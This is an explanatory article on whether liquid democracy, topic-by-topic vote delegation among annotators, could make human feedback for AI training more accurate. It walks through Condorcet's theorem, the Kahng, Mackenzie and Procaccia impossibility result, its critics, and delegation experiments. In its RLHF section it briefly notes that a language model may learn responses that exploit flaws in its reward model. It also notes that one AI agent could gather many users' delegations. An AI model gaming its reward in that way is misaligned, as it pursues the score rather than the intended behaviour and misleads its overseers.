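# Liquid democracy for AI oversight: does topic-by-topic vote delegation make human feedback more accurate?

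## How delegated voting works and why it has been suggested for AI feedback

In liquid democracy, each person either votes directly on a question or delegates their vote to someone they trust, usually for one topic at a time. That person can cast the vote or pass it on, and the original voter can take it back at any time. Political parties and online organisations have used versions of this system.

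Some researchers have suggested using delegated voting to combine the human judgements that developers use to train and check AI systems. AI companies pay people, called annotators, to say which of two AI answers is better, but annotators do not always know enough to tell. If an annotator could pass their vote on a chemistry question to a colleague who knows chemistry, the group's answer might be right more often. But each delegated vote also leaves one fewer person judging the question, which might make the group less accurate.

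### A vote among five people

Suppose five annotators, Ana, Ben, Chloe, David and Esra, have to decide which of two answers to a medical question is correct. Ana delegates to Ben. Ben knows some medicine but thinks Chloe, a nurse, knows more, so he delegates to her. Esra also delegates to Chloe. Chloe and David vote directly.

A delegation graph shows this arrangement with a point for each person and an arrow from each delegator to their chosen delegate. Delegation is transitive, meaning that delegates pass on the votes they have received along with their own, so Ana's vote goes through Ben to Chloe. Chloe therefore casts four votes and David casts one. They are the final voters, the people who vote instead of delegating, and the number of votes each casts is their voting weight. Chloe outvotes David if they disagree, and critics of the system worry about super-voters like her, whose weight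 is far above that of most others.

Now Ben reads the two answers and decides to vote himself. Chloe loses his vote and also Ana's, which had reached Chloe only through Ben. Ben and Chloe now have two votes each and David has one, so David, who previously had no influence, decides the result whenever the other two disagree. On a question about contract law, the same five people might delegate quite differently, with Chloe delegating to David.

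Delegations can also run in a circle. Suppose Chloe has doubts and delegates to Ana, who delegates to Ben, who delegates to Chloe. If delegating means giving up the right to vote on that question, nobody in the circle votes. Four votes are lost, including Esra's, and David decides alone. Much of the academic literature treats cycles as a defect for this reason. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different rule, which the makers of the voting platform LiquidFeedback favour. Under this rule, a delegation is a default that lapses on any question where the delegator votes directly. If Ben votes, he casts all four votes, and they are lost only if none of Ana, Ben and Chloe votes.

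Brill and colleagues model voters who each participate with a fixed probability and want someone like-minded to represent them when they are absent. Under mild assumptions, whenever these voters reach a stable set of choices, every connected group of delegators contains exactly one cycle. Voters form cycles because a cycle makes it more likely that someone present will represent them. An annotation project is somewhat similar, since each annotator sees only a fraction of the questions, and the default rule looks like the better fit for it.

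### From Dodgson to Ford

The idea of delegated voting developed gradually over more than a century. *The Origins of Liquid Democracy* (Behrens, 2017) traces it to Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll. In 1884 Dodgson proposed that parliamentary candidates be allowed to pass votes they had received to other candidates, so that fewer votes would be wasted. He argued that a voter who trusts a man enough to send him to parliament can also trust him with the vote. But in his scheme candidates, not voters, transferred the votes, and he described only a single transfer of each vote.

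In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock suggested that citizens could either represent themselves or choose a representative, whose vote would be weighted by the number of people who had chosen them. In 1969 James C. Miller imagined a computer console in every home, on which people would vote on major issues and leave minor ones to a proxy. They could withdraw the proxy on "a day-to-day or even an hour-to-hour basis". In 1995 Rob Lanphier added separate delegates for different subjects. None of these proposals explicitly let delegates pass the votes they held to someone else.

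Ford (2002) added that last feature in *Delegative Democracy*, and Behrens thinks he may have been the first to do so. Two years later, James Green-Armytage gave a practical reason for it. He wrote that most voters do not know anyone who has read every version of a trade bill, but their proxies, or their proxies' proxies, might. A chain of delegation can therefore reach expertise that the first voter could never have found, but only if the people along it are good at recognising who knows more than they do.

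The name "liquid democracy" is about as old as Ford's earlier paper and seems to come from a user called "sayke" on a now-closed wiki. Ford (2020), in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, acknowledges that the term has no standard definition. The closest thing to one is a list of five features in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey of the mathematical literature by Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos: people can vote directly, delegate their vote, delegate by topic, pass on votes delegated to them, and revoke or reassign their delegations. Most of the 38 papers they collected leave out some of these features, and most treat delegation as a one-time event. Grossi and colleagues also report a severe lack of data on how real people delegate.

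### How human judgements train AI systems

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to imitate good answers that people have written. Developers often then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains how it works.

Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The records of their choices are the preference data. From these the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training pushes the scores of preferred responses up and those of rejected responses down. The usual assumption is that the probability of an annotator preferring response *a* to response *b* depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

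P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Two responses with equal scores should each be chosen half the time, and a response that scores one point higher than the other should be chosen about 73% of the time. In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, because it may otherwise learn to produce responses that exploit flaws in the reward model.

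Developers collect comparisons because comparing two answers is much easier than writing a good one, but it is not always easy. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma and another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator correctly preferred Ramaphosa. An annotator who did not follow South African politics would have had to guess or look it up, and a wrong guess would have looked the same in the data as a right one. Such a mistake can affect more than one comparison, because the developer applies the reward model to a great many responses that no annotator sees.

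Human comparisons are now only one of several sources of training signal. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model makes the comparisons. For some tasks, developers can use rewards that a program verifies. Laboratories still pay people, however. In its September 2026 system card (a report on model testing published with a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes using data generated by other models and training towards a written constitution. It also says it engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

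This human work is hard to scale because there are far more outputs than people to read them. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the reward model as a stand-in for annotators because their time is limited. But a reward model does not correct its annotators' mistakes. Outputs are also becoming more specialised. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 tends to make mistakes in biology and chemistry that take significant expertise to catch. Additional annotators without that expertise will not catch them.

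One response is to give some annotators more say than others. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that developers should weight feedback by the reliability of the person giving it, and disputes the assumption that more annotators mean better feedback. But somebody has to measure reliability topic by topic, and the hardest questions may have no answer key to measure it against. Agreement between annotators is a poor substitute, because people who agree may share a mistake. OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 partly because they often agreed with each other, about 76% of the time, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

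Delegation would leave the weighting to the annotators. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest it in their position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one decision. They point out that ordinary RLHF already combines preferences, but implicitly and in a way that is hard to see or defend. They then consider who should give feedback when a developer cannot ask everyone affected. The developer could draw a representative sample, or people could elect representatives. A third option, modelled on liquid democracy, would let stakeholders hand their "feedback rights" to other people, who could pass them on again.

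That is one sentence in a long paper, with no mechanism or test, and it concerns who gets represented more than who is right. Elsewhere, Conitzer and colleagues argue that input from diverse people should generally give more accurate feedback on questions of fact, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. That argument is in tension with delegation, which reduces the number of people who look at each question.

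Others have explored related ideas. The Hoover Institution's *Liquid Democracy* (2025), a video by the political scientist Andrew Hall, lists AI oversight among the system's applications, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) discusses people delegating to AI agents. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies delegation to a language model's own answers. Nobody appears to have published a test of delegation on human preference data, so arguments for or against it have to rest on theory and on how people have delegated in other settings.

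### When fewer judges are better

Accuracy is defined only for questions with a correct answer, and much of what annotators judge, such as tone, has none. When a question has a correct answer, a voter's competence is the probability of judging it correctly. The baseline is direct voting, in which everyone votes with weight one and the majority decides.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed why direct voting can be accurate. Suppose an odd number of people, at least three, choose between two answers. Each has the same competence *p*, the probability of being right, which is above one half but below 1. Their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With *p* = 0.6, one person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine about 73%,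 and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. The effect reverses when *p* is below one half. With *p* = 0.4, a majority vote of nine is right only 27% of the time, and adding people lowers its accuracy further.

Real groups have members of unequal skill, and for them equal votes are generally not the best rule. If both answers are equally likely at the outset, a vote from someone with competence *p* multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). For independent voters these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The most accurate rule therefore gives each voter a weight of

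*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and picks the answer with more total weight behind it. This is the weighted-majority rule. Someone who is guessing gets a weight of zero. Someone with competence 0.7 gets about 2.1 times the weight of someone with 0.6.

Delegation is a rough way to give voters unequal weights, and it loses the judgements of those who delegate. The weighted-majority rule avoids this by keeping everyone's judgement and giving some less weight. To show how much this matters, the table gives the probability that a group of nine voters is right, in two versions of the group. Three of the voters are experts, six are not, and all nine err independently.

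| Who holds the votes | Experts 0.7, others 0.6 | Experts 0.8, others 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct voting, one vote each | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Three non-experts delegate, one to each expert | 79.7% | 87.7% |
| All six non-experts delegate, two to each expert | 78.4% | 89.6% |
| One expert holds all nine votes | 70.0% | 80.0% |

The gain from delegation is the probability that the delegated vote is correct minus the probability that direct voting is correct. For the first group, this gain is negative in every row. Even when all six non-experts choose the right delegates and spread their votes perfectly among them, the group loses 1.6 percentage points. This is because the non-experts are each right 60% of the time, so their votes contain some information, which delegation discards. The weighted-majority rule keeps their votes at a lower weight and reaches 81.0%.

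In the second group, the same even split gains 9.0 points. An expert's vote there should count nearly seven times as much as a non-expert's, so any two experts who agree should outvote everyone else combined. The weighted-majority rule then always gives the same result as a plain majority of the three experts, so delegation does as well as any rule could. When the experts have a competence of 0.7, the even split beats direct voting only if the other six have a competence below about 0.59.

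Concentrating votes can undo the benefit of delegation even when the skill gap is wide. Giving all the weight to one expert lowers accuracy by 10.0 points in the first group and by 0.6 points in the second, even though the second group's expert is far more skilled than most of its direct voters.

A single figure for concentration is useful when comparing groups of different sizes. The effective number of voters is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

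*N* = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

*N* equals the number of final voters when all weights are equal, and it falls as weight concentrates. For the nine voters, *N* is 9 under direct voting, 5.4 when three people delegate, 3 when all six do, and 1 when a single expert holds every vote. Among the five annotators, *N* is 25/17, or about 1.5, when Chloe casts four votes and David one, and it rises to 25/9, or about 2.8, once Ben votes for himself. The formula has a statistical basis because, if the final voters are equally competent and err independently, the share of weight behind the correct answer varies from question to question as much as it would among *N* people with one vote each.

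The example favors delegation because all six non-experts knew who the experts were. If five of them had instead delegated to the most confident non-expert, that person would have held six of the nine votes. Accuracy in the second group would have dropped to 55%, and the experts could not have changed the result. In a real group, the effect of delegation therefore depends first on whether people choose better judges than themselves, and then on how concentrated the votes become among those they choose.

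Accuracy also depends on whether the final voters' errors are independent, which the effective number of voters does not measure because it is based only on weights. Suppose the three experts in the second group learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes. The even split still has an effective number of 3, but it is now only as accurate as one expert, at 80%. Direct voting also falls, to 77.7%, so delegation still helps, but its gain shrinks from 9.0 percentage points to 2.3.

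## The impossibility result of Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia

Ideally, annotators could follow a delegation rule without knowing what everyone else was doing, and the rule would never make a large group noticeably less accurate. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) proved in *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* that no such rule ever makes a large group much more accurate either. A longer version with the same title (2021) contains the full proof. The result is surprising because the model favours delegation by assuming that people never delegate to anyone less competent than themselves.

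### The model and the theorem

*n* voters face one question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has a fixed competence, and those who vote do so independently. A network records who knows whom. A voter "approves" someone they know if that person's competence exceeds their own by at least a fixed margin α > 0. Voters may delegate only to people they approve, so competence rises at every step of a delegation chain and cycles cannot form.

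A delegation mechanism is a rule that gives each voter a probability of voting directly and a probability of delegating to each person they approve. Voters make these random choices before the weighted vote takes place.

A mechanism is local if a voter's delegation probabilities depend only on whom they know and which of those people they approve. "Delegate to a random person you approve" and "delegate only if you approve fewer than half of the people you know" are both local rules. A rule against delegating to anyone who already holds many votes is not local, because it depends on other people's choices.

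Kahng and colleagues ask for two properties, both of which concern a mechanism's gain over direct voting in the same network:

- **Positive gain:** there is a fixed amount γ > 0 such that, for every large enough *n*, the gain is at least γ in at least one network of *n* voters.
- **Do no harm:** for every ε > 0, however small, there is a group size beyond which the gain is at least −ε in every network.

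Both requirements are modest. Positive gain requires only one favourable network at each size. A mechanism can hurt small groups and still do no harm if its worst loss shrinks to zero as groups grow. The theorem is that no local mechanism has both properties, whatever the margin α.

### A star of 101 people

The simplest harmful network is a star. Suppose 100 people, each with a competence of 0.6, know only one other person, the hub, whose competence is 0.7. They all approve the hub and delegate to it. The hub casts all 101 votes, and the group is right 70% of the time. If everyone voted directly, the group would be right about 98% of the time.

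As the group grows, the accuracy of direct voting approaches 100% while the hub's stays at 70%, so the loss from delegating approaches 30 percentage points. Each delegator made a sensible choice, swapping a judge who is right 60% of the time for one who is right 70% of the time, but the group loses accuracy because it has replaced 101 independent judgements with one.

Accuracy falls well before all 100 have delegated. If ten delegate, the group is right about 93% of the time. If 20 delegate, the figure is about 79%, because the other 80 usually cannot outvote the hub when it is wrong. Once 50 delegate, the hub holds 51 of the 101 votes and decides alone.

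### Why no local rule avoids the problem

Forbidding people to delegate when they know only one better judge would protect this star, but it would also block delegation where it helps. Consider a large group of pairs in which one member has a competence of 0.3 and the other 0.7, and each knows only their partner. Direct voting is right about half the time. If the weaker members all delegate, every final voter has a competence of 0.7, and accuracy approaches 100% as the number of pairs grows. But the weaker member of a pair, like someone on the edge of the star, knows only one person and approves that person, so a local mechanism has to treat both people alike.

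The proof extends this argument to every local mechanism. If a mechanism has positive gain, some voter in some network must delegate with a probability ρ above zero. If this voter knows *m* people and approves *k* of them, any other voter who does the same must also delegate with probability ρ. Kahng and colleagues therefore build a network with *k* equally competent centres and a great many "leaves", each of whom knows all the centres and *m* − *k* other leaves. The leaves are as competent as one another but less competent than the centres, so each leaf approves only the centres and delegates with probability ρ.

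This may not be enough if ρ is small. In a very large star where 10% of the leaves delegate and the rest are right 60% of the time, the remaining leaves supply correct votes equal to 54% of the total, so they can outvote a mistaken hub. The proof deals with this by adding isolated voters who know nobody. Their competence is set so that direct voting wins by a narrow margin. The margin is wide enough to make direct voting almost certainly right, but smaller than the number of correct votes lost when leaves delegate. If all the centres are wrong, the remaining voters then fall short of a majority. This happens with probability

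(1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the competence of a centre. The probability does not shrink as the group grows, so the mechanism fails to do no harm. Telling voters which of the people they approve is most competent would not help, because the centres are all equally good.

The guaranteed loss may be tiny, however. If centres have a competence of 0.75, it is 25 percentage points with one centre, 1.6 with three and about 0.1 with five. The actual loss can be much larger. If every leaf delegates and the votes divide evenly among three centres with a competence of 0.7, the group is wrong whenever at least two centres are wrong, which happens 21.6% of the time.

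### A cap on voting weight

A mechanism that is not local can have both properties. Kahng and colleagues give the example of Greedy Cap, which starts from a full list of who approves whom and a maximum voting weight. It finds the voter approved by the most others and assigns delegations to that person up to the maximum. It then sets aside that voter and their delegators and repeats with everyone else. No vote moves more than one step. In the star of 101 people, a cap of five would give the hub four extra votes and leave 96 people voting for themselves. The group would be right about 97% of the time, close to the 98% under direct voting.

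Greedy Cap has both properties if the cap grows without limit as *n* grows, but more slowly than the square root of log *n*. Each delegated vote raises the expected number of correct votes by at least α. Delegation also makes the total more variable, because one person may now cast several votes the same way, but the cap limits this variability. If direct voting would choose correctly by a wide margin, delegated voting also chooses correctly. If the vote would be close, either many people delegate and the increase in expected correct votes outweighs the added variability, or few delegate and the result hardly changes.

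The square root of log *n* grows slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 2.1 for 100 voters and 3.7 for a million. But the theorem restricts only how fast the cap grows, so a developer cannot use it to choose a cap for a panel of 100.

It also requires every competence to stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Kahng and colleagues give an example without this condition, in which all but two voters are certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The other two have competences of 1/3 and 2/3, and the certain voters split so that the group is right if either of these two is. Direct voting succeeds with probability 7/9, but if the weaker voter delegates to the stronger, the probability falls to 2/3, however large the group is.

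Greedy Cap needs a central authority that knows all the approvals and decides where votes go. That would be a serious objection in a national election, but an AI developer already runs the annotators' software and could easily enforce a cap. The developer would find it much harder to know whether each annotator's approvals were correct.

### An objection to delegating upwards

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, question whether people would delegate to better judges, and whether they should. Someone who is right only 10% of the time probably holds the wrong answer with confidence, so a person who is usually right looks badly misinformed to them. They therefore assume that voters with competence below one half can delegate only to people who are even less competent, while voters above one half still delegate to more competent people.

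Under this assumption they prove that any local mechanism can fall almost 1/2 − α below the better of two alternatives, direct voting and full delegation to one "guru". With α = 0.1, the loss is nearly 40 percentage points. Their network contains the guru, followers who can delegate only to the guru, and isolated partisans whose votes are certain. If the partisans split so that the correct answer wins only if every follower votes for it, the followers should all delegate, since a large group voting separately will almost certainly include someone who is wrong. If the correct answer can win with slightly fewer than half of the followers' votes, they should all vote directly. The followers cannot tell which situation they are in, so any rule they follow does badly in at least one.

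The theorem compares delegation with whichever alternative is better in a given network, so it does not show that delegation can be worse than both at once. A five-person example in the same paper comes closer to showing that. The voters have competences of 100%, 50%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and different delegations give quite different results:

| Delegations | Group is right |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
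| The 60% voter delegates to a 50% voter | 67.5% |
| The 60% voter and a 50% voter both delegate to the 70% voter | 70% |
| The 60% voter delegates to one 50% voter, and the other 50% voter delegates to the 70% voter | 85% |

In the third row, everyone who delegates chooses a better judge, but the 70% voter decides alone. The last row gives the best result even though it includes a delegation to a worse judge. In that row, two people hold two votes each and the voter who is always right holds one, so the group is right if either of the two-vote holders is right.

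A larger example is more extreme. Suppose 100 of 201 voters are always wrong. The others form a star, with 100 leaves who are each right 99% of the time and a hub who is right 98% of the time. A direct vote is right only if all 101 of them are, which happens about 36% of the time. If the leaves delegate to the slightly less competent hub, the group is right 98% of the time.

Caragiannis and Micha also show that finding the best delegations is NP-hard, so no known method works quickly for every large network. Even getting within 1/16 of the highest achievable probability of being right is NP-hard. They question whether voters acting separately could find good delegations if a coordinator with full information cannot.

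### The reply by Butterworth and Booth

Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, answer that people choose delegates mainly out of trust, and usually before seeing the question. A voter who has not seen the question has no hunch about the answer that a delegate could confirm. They estimate that about 90% of delegations would be preset, but this figure is little more than a guess, because they extrapolate it from German Pirate Party data that do not separate preset delegations from those made during a debate. Their argument still seems reasonable for annotators, who might well name a delegate for chemistry before seeing any chemistry questions.

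Butterworth and Booth accept that voters in a new network may still trust charlatans, and expect voters to identify the charlatans by reviewing their voting records. Annotators could do this only if the developer checked some of the answers and told them the results.

They also argue that harmful stars would be rare in a much larger network and that opposite structures would cancel them out, but they have no data on how often either occurs. Their argument also relies on limits on voting weight, the remedy Kahng and colleagues had already proposed. Their reply therefore supports delegation with a cap but does not refute the original impossibility theorem.

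They are more convincing on computational hardness. They point out that liquid democracy does not need the best possible delegations, only better results than the system it would replace, which they take to be representative democracy. In AI feedback, liquid democracy would instead replace direct voting or a weighted vote. Those may be harder to beat, but the same reasoning applies.

### Do the premises hold for annotators?

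Under the impossibility theorem, every local mechanism with positive gain fails in some network, but the theorem does not establish how common such networks are. Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, found that local mechanisms can both have positive gain and do no harm in several natural kinds of network. One is the complete network, in which everyone knows everyone, much as annotators might if they could browse each other's profiles. There, voters who approve enough people delegate to one of them at random. A gain is guaranteed when enough voters delegate and average competence is slightly below one half, where direct voting tends to fail.

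The random choice matters because it spreads the votes. Annotators who could see a leaderboard would probably pick whoever was at the top, so the delegations in a complete network would form a star. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) gets positive results by requiring the two properties to hold only with high probability, but it too needs the largest voting weight to grow more slowly than the group. *Toward Web 4.0* takes such results to mean that the worst case is unlikely in practice, but warns that a single capable AI agent could collect delegations from many users.

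Group size and the gap in skill also matter. Do no harm is a property of very large groups, and a developer may collect only a few judgements on each comparison. The next table shows how stars of different sizes perform:

| People around the hub | Their competence | Hub's competence | Direct voting | Everyone delegates to the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 69.6% | 70% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 71.7% | 70% |
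| 100 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 98% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 86% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 53% | 90% |

Delegating to the hub has little effect on accuracy in a group of three or five. In a large group, it makes the decision much less accurate if the other members know something about the question, and much more accurate if they are guessing. The case for delegation is therefore strongest on specialist questions that most annotators cannot judge, and weakest on questions where a large panel would do well anyway.

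It is doubtful that annotators err independently, since they read the same guidelines and may consult the same websites. Shared errors keep direct voting from becoming almost certain to be right, so delegating to the centre of a star may lose less accuracy than the theorem suggests. Shared errors can also make it harder to choose a delegate. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies voters who delegate before some public information arrives and vote afterwards. For annotators, that information could be a revised guideline or a misleading article.

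In one of their examples, half the voters always have a competence of 0.6. The other half have 0.3 or 1.0, depending on which of two equally likely reports appears, so their average is 0.65. Direct voting in a large group succeeds only after the favourable report, which appears half the time. If each variable voter delegates to a different steady voter, accuracy approaches 100%, even though the steady voters have the lower average. People who choose an annotator as their delegate by average score on test questions could therefore choose the wrong one.

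Gilbert and colleagues also describe a complete network in which one voter has a competence of either 1.0 or 0.4, averaging 0.7, and everyone else has 0.6. If all the others delegate to that voter, the group is right 70% of the time, while direct voting becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Most of this loss comes from giving one person all the votes, since a voter with a constant competence of 0.7 would do no better on average. But when that voter's competence is 0.4, the group is right only 40% of the time.

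The premise least likely to hold is that annotators always delegate to someone better. An annotator who is guessing about a chemistry answer has the most to gain from finding an expert, but may also struggle to recognise one. Because the premise favours delegation, dropping it does not weaken the impossibility theorem, and real groups could lose more accuracy than the examples suggest. Kahng and colleagues expect their positive result for capped delegation to hold even if some people delegate to someone less competent, as long as delegation still raises average competence by a fixed amount.

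## Random delegation and six experiments among people who know each other

The impossibility theorem covers every network, including those built to make delegation fail. In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (final version 2025), Berinsky and colleagues study what usually happens when people choose their delegates partly by chance. They prove that under fairly mild conditions, delegation is very unlikely to harm a large group. They also report six experiments on how people delegate in practice.

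*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) had already presented the theory, without experiments, and concluded that decentralised delegation is "inherently self-regulatory". In the 2025 version, the same team claims only that it can be.

### Two functions in place of a network

In this model, anyone can delegate to anyone. Each voter's competence comes at random from a fixed distribution, and two functions describe how voters behave:

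- *q*(*x*) is the probability that a voter with competence *x* delegates.
- φ(*x*, *y*) is the relative weight that a voter with competence *x* gives to a possible delegate with competence *y*.

A voter who delegates chooses among the other people with probabilities proportional to φ. Suppose φ is the other person's competence, and the three possible delegates have competences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The weights add up to 2, so a delegator picks these people 25%, 30% and 45% of the time. If the voter delegates 40% of the time, the most competent of the three receives the vote 18% of the time.

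Voters do not have to know anyone's competence for this to work. φ only describes a tendency, which could come from reputation or past conversations, and it can include the chance that the voter has heard of the other person. Delegations can form cycles, and the model takes the worst case by counting everyone in a cycle, and everyone whose vote flows into it, as wrong.

Because competences and delegations are now random, the two properties from the impossibility theorem need to hold only with high probability. A model does no harm if, for any small ε and δ, the gain in a large enough group is at least −ε with probability above 1 − δ. Positive gain is now a stricter requirement. For at least one distribution of competence, the gain must approach 100 percentage points, meaning that direct voting is almost certainly wrong and delegated voting almost certainly right.

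### The core lemma

Berinsky and colleagues base all their positive results on one lemma. Let *w*<sub>i</sub> be the voting weight of voter *i*, which is zero for anyone who delegates, and let *p*<sub>i</sub> be that voter's competence. Delegation does no harm if two conditions hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters *n* grows:

- max *w*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *C*(*n*), where *C*(*n*)/*n* shrinks to zero
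- Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>i</sub> − Σ*p*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 2α*n*, for some fixed α > 0

The largest voting weight must grow more slowly than the group, and delegation must raise the average competence behind each vote by a fixed margin.

Limiting weight makes the result predictable. The expected number of correct votes after delegation is Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>i</sub>. If no votes are lost in cycles, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√*N*), where *N* is the effective number of voters. *N* is at least *n*/*C*(*n*), so it grows without limit as *n* increases, and the share of correct votes settles close to the voters' average competence, weighted by the votes each holds.

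Because of this rise in competence, if the group's average competence is at least ½ − α, delegation raises it to at least ½ + α, and the delegated vote is almost certainly right. If the average is lower, direct voting is almost certainly wrong, so delegation can do almost no harm. Positive gain follows if, in addition, there is a distribution for which average competence is clearly below one half before delegation and clearly above it afterwards.

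For example, suppose 1,010 voters are each right 48% of the time, and delegation leaves 101 final voters who hold ten votes each and are each right 53% of the time. Direct voting is right about 10% of the time and delegated voting about 73%. If the group were a hundred times larger and each final voter still held ten votes, direct voting would almost certainly be wrong and delegated voting almost certainly right. A star, where everyone delegates to one person, does not meet the lemma's condition because that person's weight is as large as the whole group.

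### Why no voter collects too many votes

Berinsky and colleagues look for kinds of behaviour that meet both conditions. They study three and prove that each does no harm and has positive gain as long as competence varies continuously across the population.

In **upward delegation**, everyone delegates with the same probability *d*, below 1, and always to a random person more competent than themselves. We can see how votes accumulate by adding voters one at a time, from most to least competent, and putting people in the same bin if their votes end with the same final voter.

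1. The most competent voter has nobody better to choose, so this person votes directly and starts the first bin.
2. The next voter either votes directly, with probability 1 − *d*, and starts a second bin, or delegates to the first voter and joins the first bin.
3. Each later voter also starts a new bin with probability 1 − *d*. Otherwise the voter picks one of the people already in the bins, who are all more competent, and joins that person's bin, because the vote travels on to whoever started it.

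Since delegators pick people at random, they are more likely to join larger bins. If three bins hold one, two and three people, a delegator joins them with probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Mathematicians call this an infinite Pólya urn process. Because larger bins tend to grow faster, it seems that one bin might eventually hold nearly everyone.

However, new bins keep appearing, and some of the later people join those instead of the old ones. A bin holding *u* of the first *t* people gains the next person with probability *du*/*t*, so its expected percentage growth is only *d* times the group's. The expected size of the first bin therefore grows roughly as *n*<sup>*d*</sup>. If *d* were 1, no new bins would appear and the first would hold everyone.

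The proof has to bound the largest bin, which may not be the first. Berinsky and colleagues use expected sizes to bound the early bins. Later bins start when many people are already in the others, so they are unlikely to grow as large. With probability approaching 1, no bin exceeds *n*<sup>δ</sup>, where δ is below 1 and depends only on *d*. Average competence rises because every delegated vote moves to someone more competent.

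"More slowly than the group" can still be very slow. The formula for expected bin size gives the share of all votes that the most competent voter should hold:

| Chance of delegating | 100 voters | 10,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 66% | 41% | 26% |

If people delegate half the time, the concentration of votes soon stops mattering as the group grows, but at 90%, the top voter in a group of a million is still expected to hold about a quarter of the votes. The theorem covers both cases, but a panel of 100 annotators who delegated 90% of the time would be close to having a single judge.

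Under **confidence-based delegation**, people are more likely to delegate the less competent they are, and they choose their delegate at random. If people delegate with an average probability *d*, each person receives *d* direct delegations on average. Each of those delegators also receives *d* on average, and so on, forming a tree of delegations. Because *d* is below 1, these trees tend to stop growing, and large ones are exponentially rare. The largest weight therefore grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, which only doubles when a group grows from a thousand people to a million.

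Random delegation can help when less competent people delegate more often, because those left to vote are then more competent on average. Suppose half of a group has a competence of 0.3 and delegates 80% of the time, while the other half has 0.6 and delegates 20% of the time. The average competence is 0.45, so direct voting fails in a large group. But four-fifths of the final voters come from the more competent half, which raises their average to 0.54, so delegated voting succeeds. People need some sense of their own limits for this to work, but they don't need to recognise experts.

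Under **general continuous delegation**, everyone delegates with the same probability, and φ rises smoothly with the delegate's competence. Better judges are therefore more likely to be chosen, though some votes still go to worse ones. A very competent person may attract more than one direct delegation on average, but the average across the whole group is still below one. The delegation trees therefore die out, and the largest weight again grows no faster than log *n*. Average competence rises because each delegator tends to pick someone above the mean.

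In all three models, φ depends only on the competences of the delegator and the delegate. Nobody attracts extra votes by being famous, already holding many delegations, or ranking first, so the results do not cover annotators who pick whoever tops a leaderboard. Berinsky and colleagues leave to future work models in which the choice of delegate depends on everyone's competence.

### How the experiments worked

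In 2022 the team tested whether real people resemble these models, using 168 people in six existing groups: two company workshops with 14 and 27 people, an undergraduate class of 22, a research department meeting of 19, and two academic conferences with 36 and 50 participants. The team wanted people who knew each other at least slightly, because strangers would not have known whom to trust. Revel (2023), a member of the team, gives a fuller account in the doctoral thesis *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance*.

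Each task consisted of eight yes-or-no questions on one topic. All six groups had to locate famous landmarks, recognise film music, interpret English idioms and predict sports results. The largest group had 12 tasks, including flags, constellations and classical composers, while the others had four.

Before seeing the questions, participants read a short description of the task and chose whether to answer all eight questions themselves or delegate them all to a named person in the group. At the end, the survey showed everyone "additional questions", which were the ones they had delegated. According to Revel, participants interviewed afterwards had not guessed why they were getting these questions.

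The design gives two results for the same people and questions. One counts everybody's own answer equally, as in direct voting, and the other counts only the final voters' answers, weighted by the delegations they received. The design also makes it possible to measure how competent the delegators were. The team estimated competence with a standard statistical model that accounts for question difficulty, and the estimates closely tracked the simple share of correct answers.

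With only eight questions, however, someone with a true competence of 70% will usually get anywhere from four to seven right. This noise tends to make the link between competence and delegation look weaker than it is.

The paper's abstract mentions 62 delegation graphs, but its discussion of concentrated power refers to 32. The smaller figure matches the main study, in which five groups had four tasks each and one group had 12. The larger figure probably includes a pilot study that Revel describes, with about 100 people in six other groups. The abstract also mentions over 11,000 votes, but the main study recorded 1,096 participant-task pairs, or fewer than 8,800 answers. The main findings therefore rest on 32 graphs from six groups, and 12 of those graphs come from the same 50 people.

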